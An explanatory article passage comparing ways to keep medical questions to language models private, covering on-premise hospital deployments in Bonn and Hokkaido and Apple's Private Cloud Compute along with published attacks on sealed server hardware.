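Hospitals can also run very large models on their own servers. In *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 comparison, the local gpt-oss-120b beat the hosted GPT-5.1 on questions about eye disease and came third overall, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

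In *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) installed the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on a server at University Hospital Bonn. The hospital's data protection and security officers approved it for records that still contained patients' names. For a week in July 2025, 22 radiologists used it in their daily work. They reported no critical errors in six of the ten tasks, including translating reports and simplifying them for patients. The worst task was writing a conclusion from the findings, where three of the 16 radiologists who tried it saw at least one critical error. The model was less reliable when it had to make a medical judgment than when the answer was already in the text.

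Nowak and colleagues also warn that local hosting alone does not make data safe. Chat histories and server logs become new files of patient information inside the hospital, and a flaw in open-source software could still leak them. The Bonn server blocks outside connections and shuts the software down if one becomes possible. The data protection officer required the hospital to delete chats within 30 days.

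Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026) went further in *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*, putting Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, inside the closed network of Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan. The model scored 480 out of 500 on Japan's 2026 medical licensing exam. The team also wrote 180 questions about the hospital's manuals, billing rules and guidelines. The model answered 10.7% of them correctly from memory and 97.2% when it could search the documents, so a local model can make up for gaps in its knowledge by searching. The platform has run since 14 September 2026 on a server with eight Nvidia H200 processors, but it does not yet connect to patients' records, so staff have to export files for it.

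Maria can't buy such a server. Her phone could run a small model that reads her whole drug list, but no study has tested whether such a model would reliably warn her about taking ibuprofen with tenofovir. A drug-interaction database stored on the phone could give that warning without relying on the model's memory.

### Sealed cloud hardware

At the opposite end of the range, Maria sends everything to a large model in the cloud, on a server built so that its operator cannot look inside. Apple announced such a service, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The server receives the text it needs for the request because the model has to read it, although Wang and colleagues describe Apple Intelligence as sending only abstracted information to the cloud. Apple's design aims to prevent anyone else from reading that text.

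Before sending Maria's message, her phone requests proof of which software the server is running. A security chip in the server provides this proof, and the phone checks it against a public log of software that Apple has released for outside researchers to inspect. If they match, the phone encrypts the message so that only servers with approved software can decrypt it. A relay run by another company hides her internet address. The server returns an encrypted answer and deletes the request.

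Apple promises that its staff cannot log in and read requests, that the server keeps nothing after answering, and that an attacker cannot steer one person's messages to a particular machine. For Maria, this would cover the gaps other methods leave. The hosted model could read "tenofovir" and give the full warning, the answer would be as private as the question, and there would be no stored conversation for a thief to steal or a court to demand. Other companies, including Google and Meta, have built similar services.

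These promises depend on the hardware and software working as designed. The phone can use the public log to check which software is running, but not whether that software has a flaw. Researchers have also attacked the sealed processors that other cloud services use. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects such as timing or memory access patterns. Others require physical access. In 2025, researchers placed cheap recording devices between Intel and AMD processors and their memory chips and extracted the secret keys that a server uses to prove that it is sealed. With such a key, an attacker could make an ordinary computer pass the phone's check and read whatever the phone sent.

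Manufacturers often exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, arguing that data centres have locks and guards. But the operator's own staff have access to the building, and sealed hardware is supposed to keep them from reading the data. Apple uses its own chips, so those particular attacks do not transfer directly, and it inspects its servers before using them. Maria would still have to trust Apple to have built and inspected them properly.
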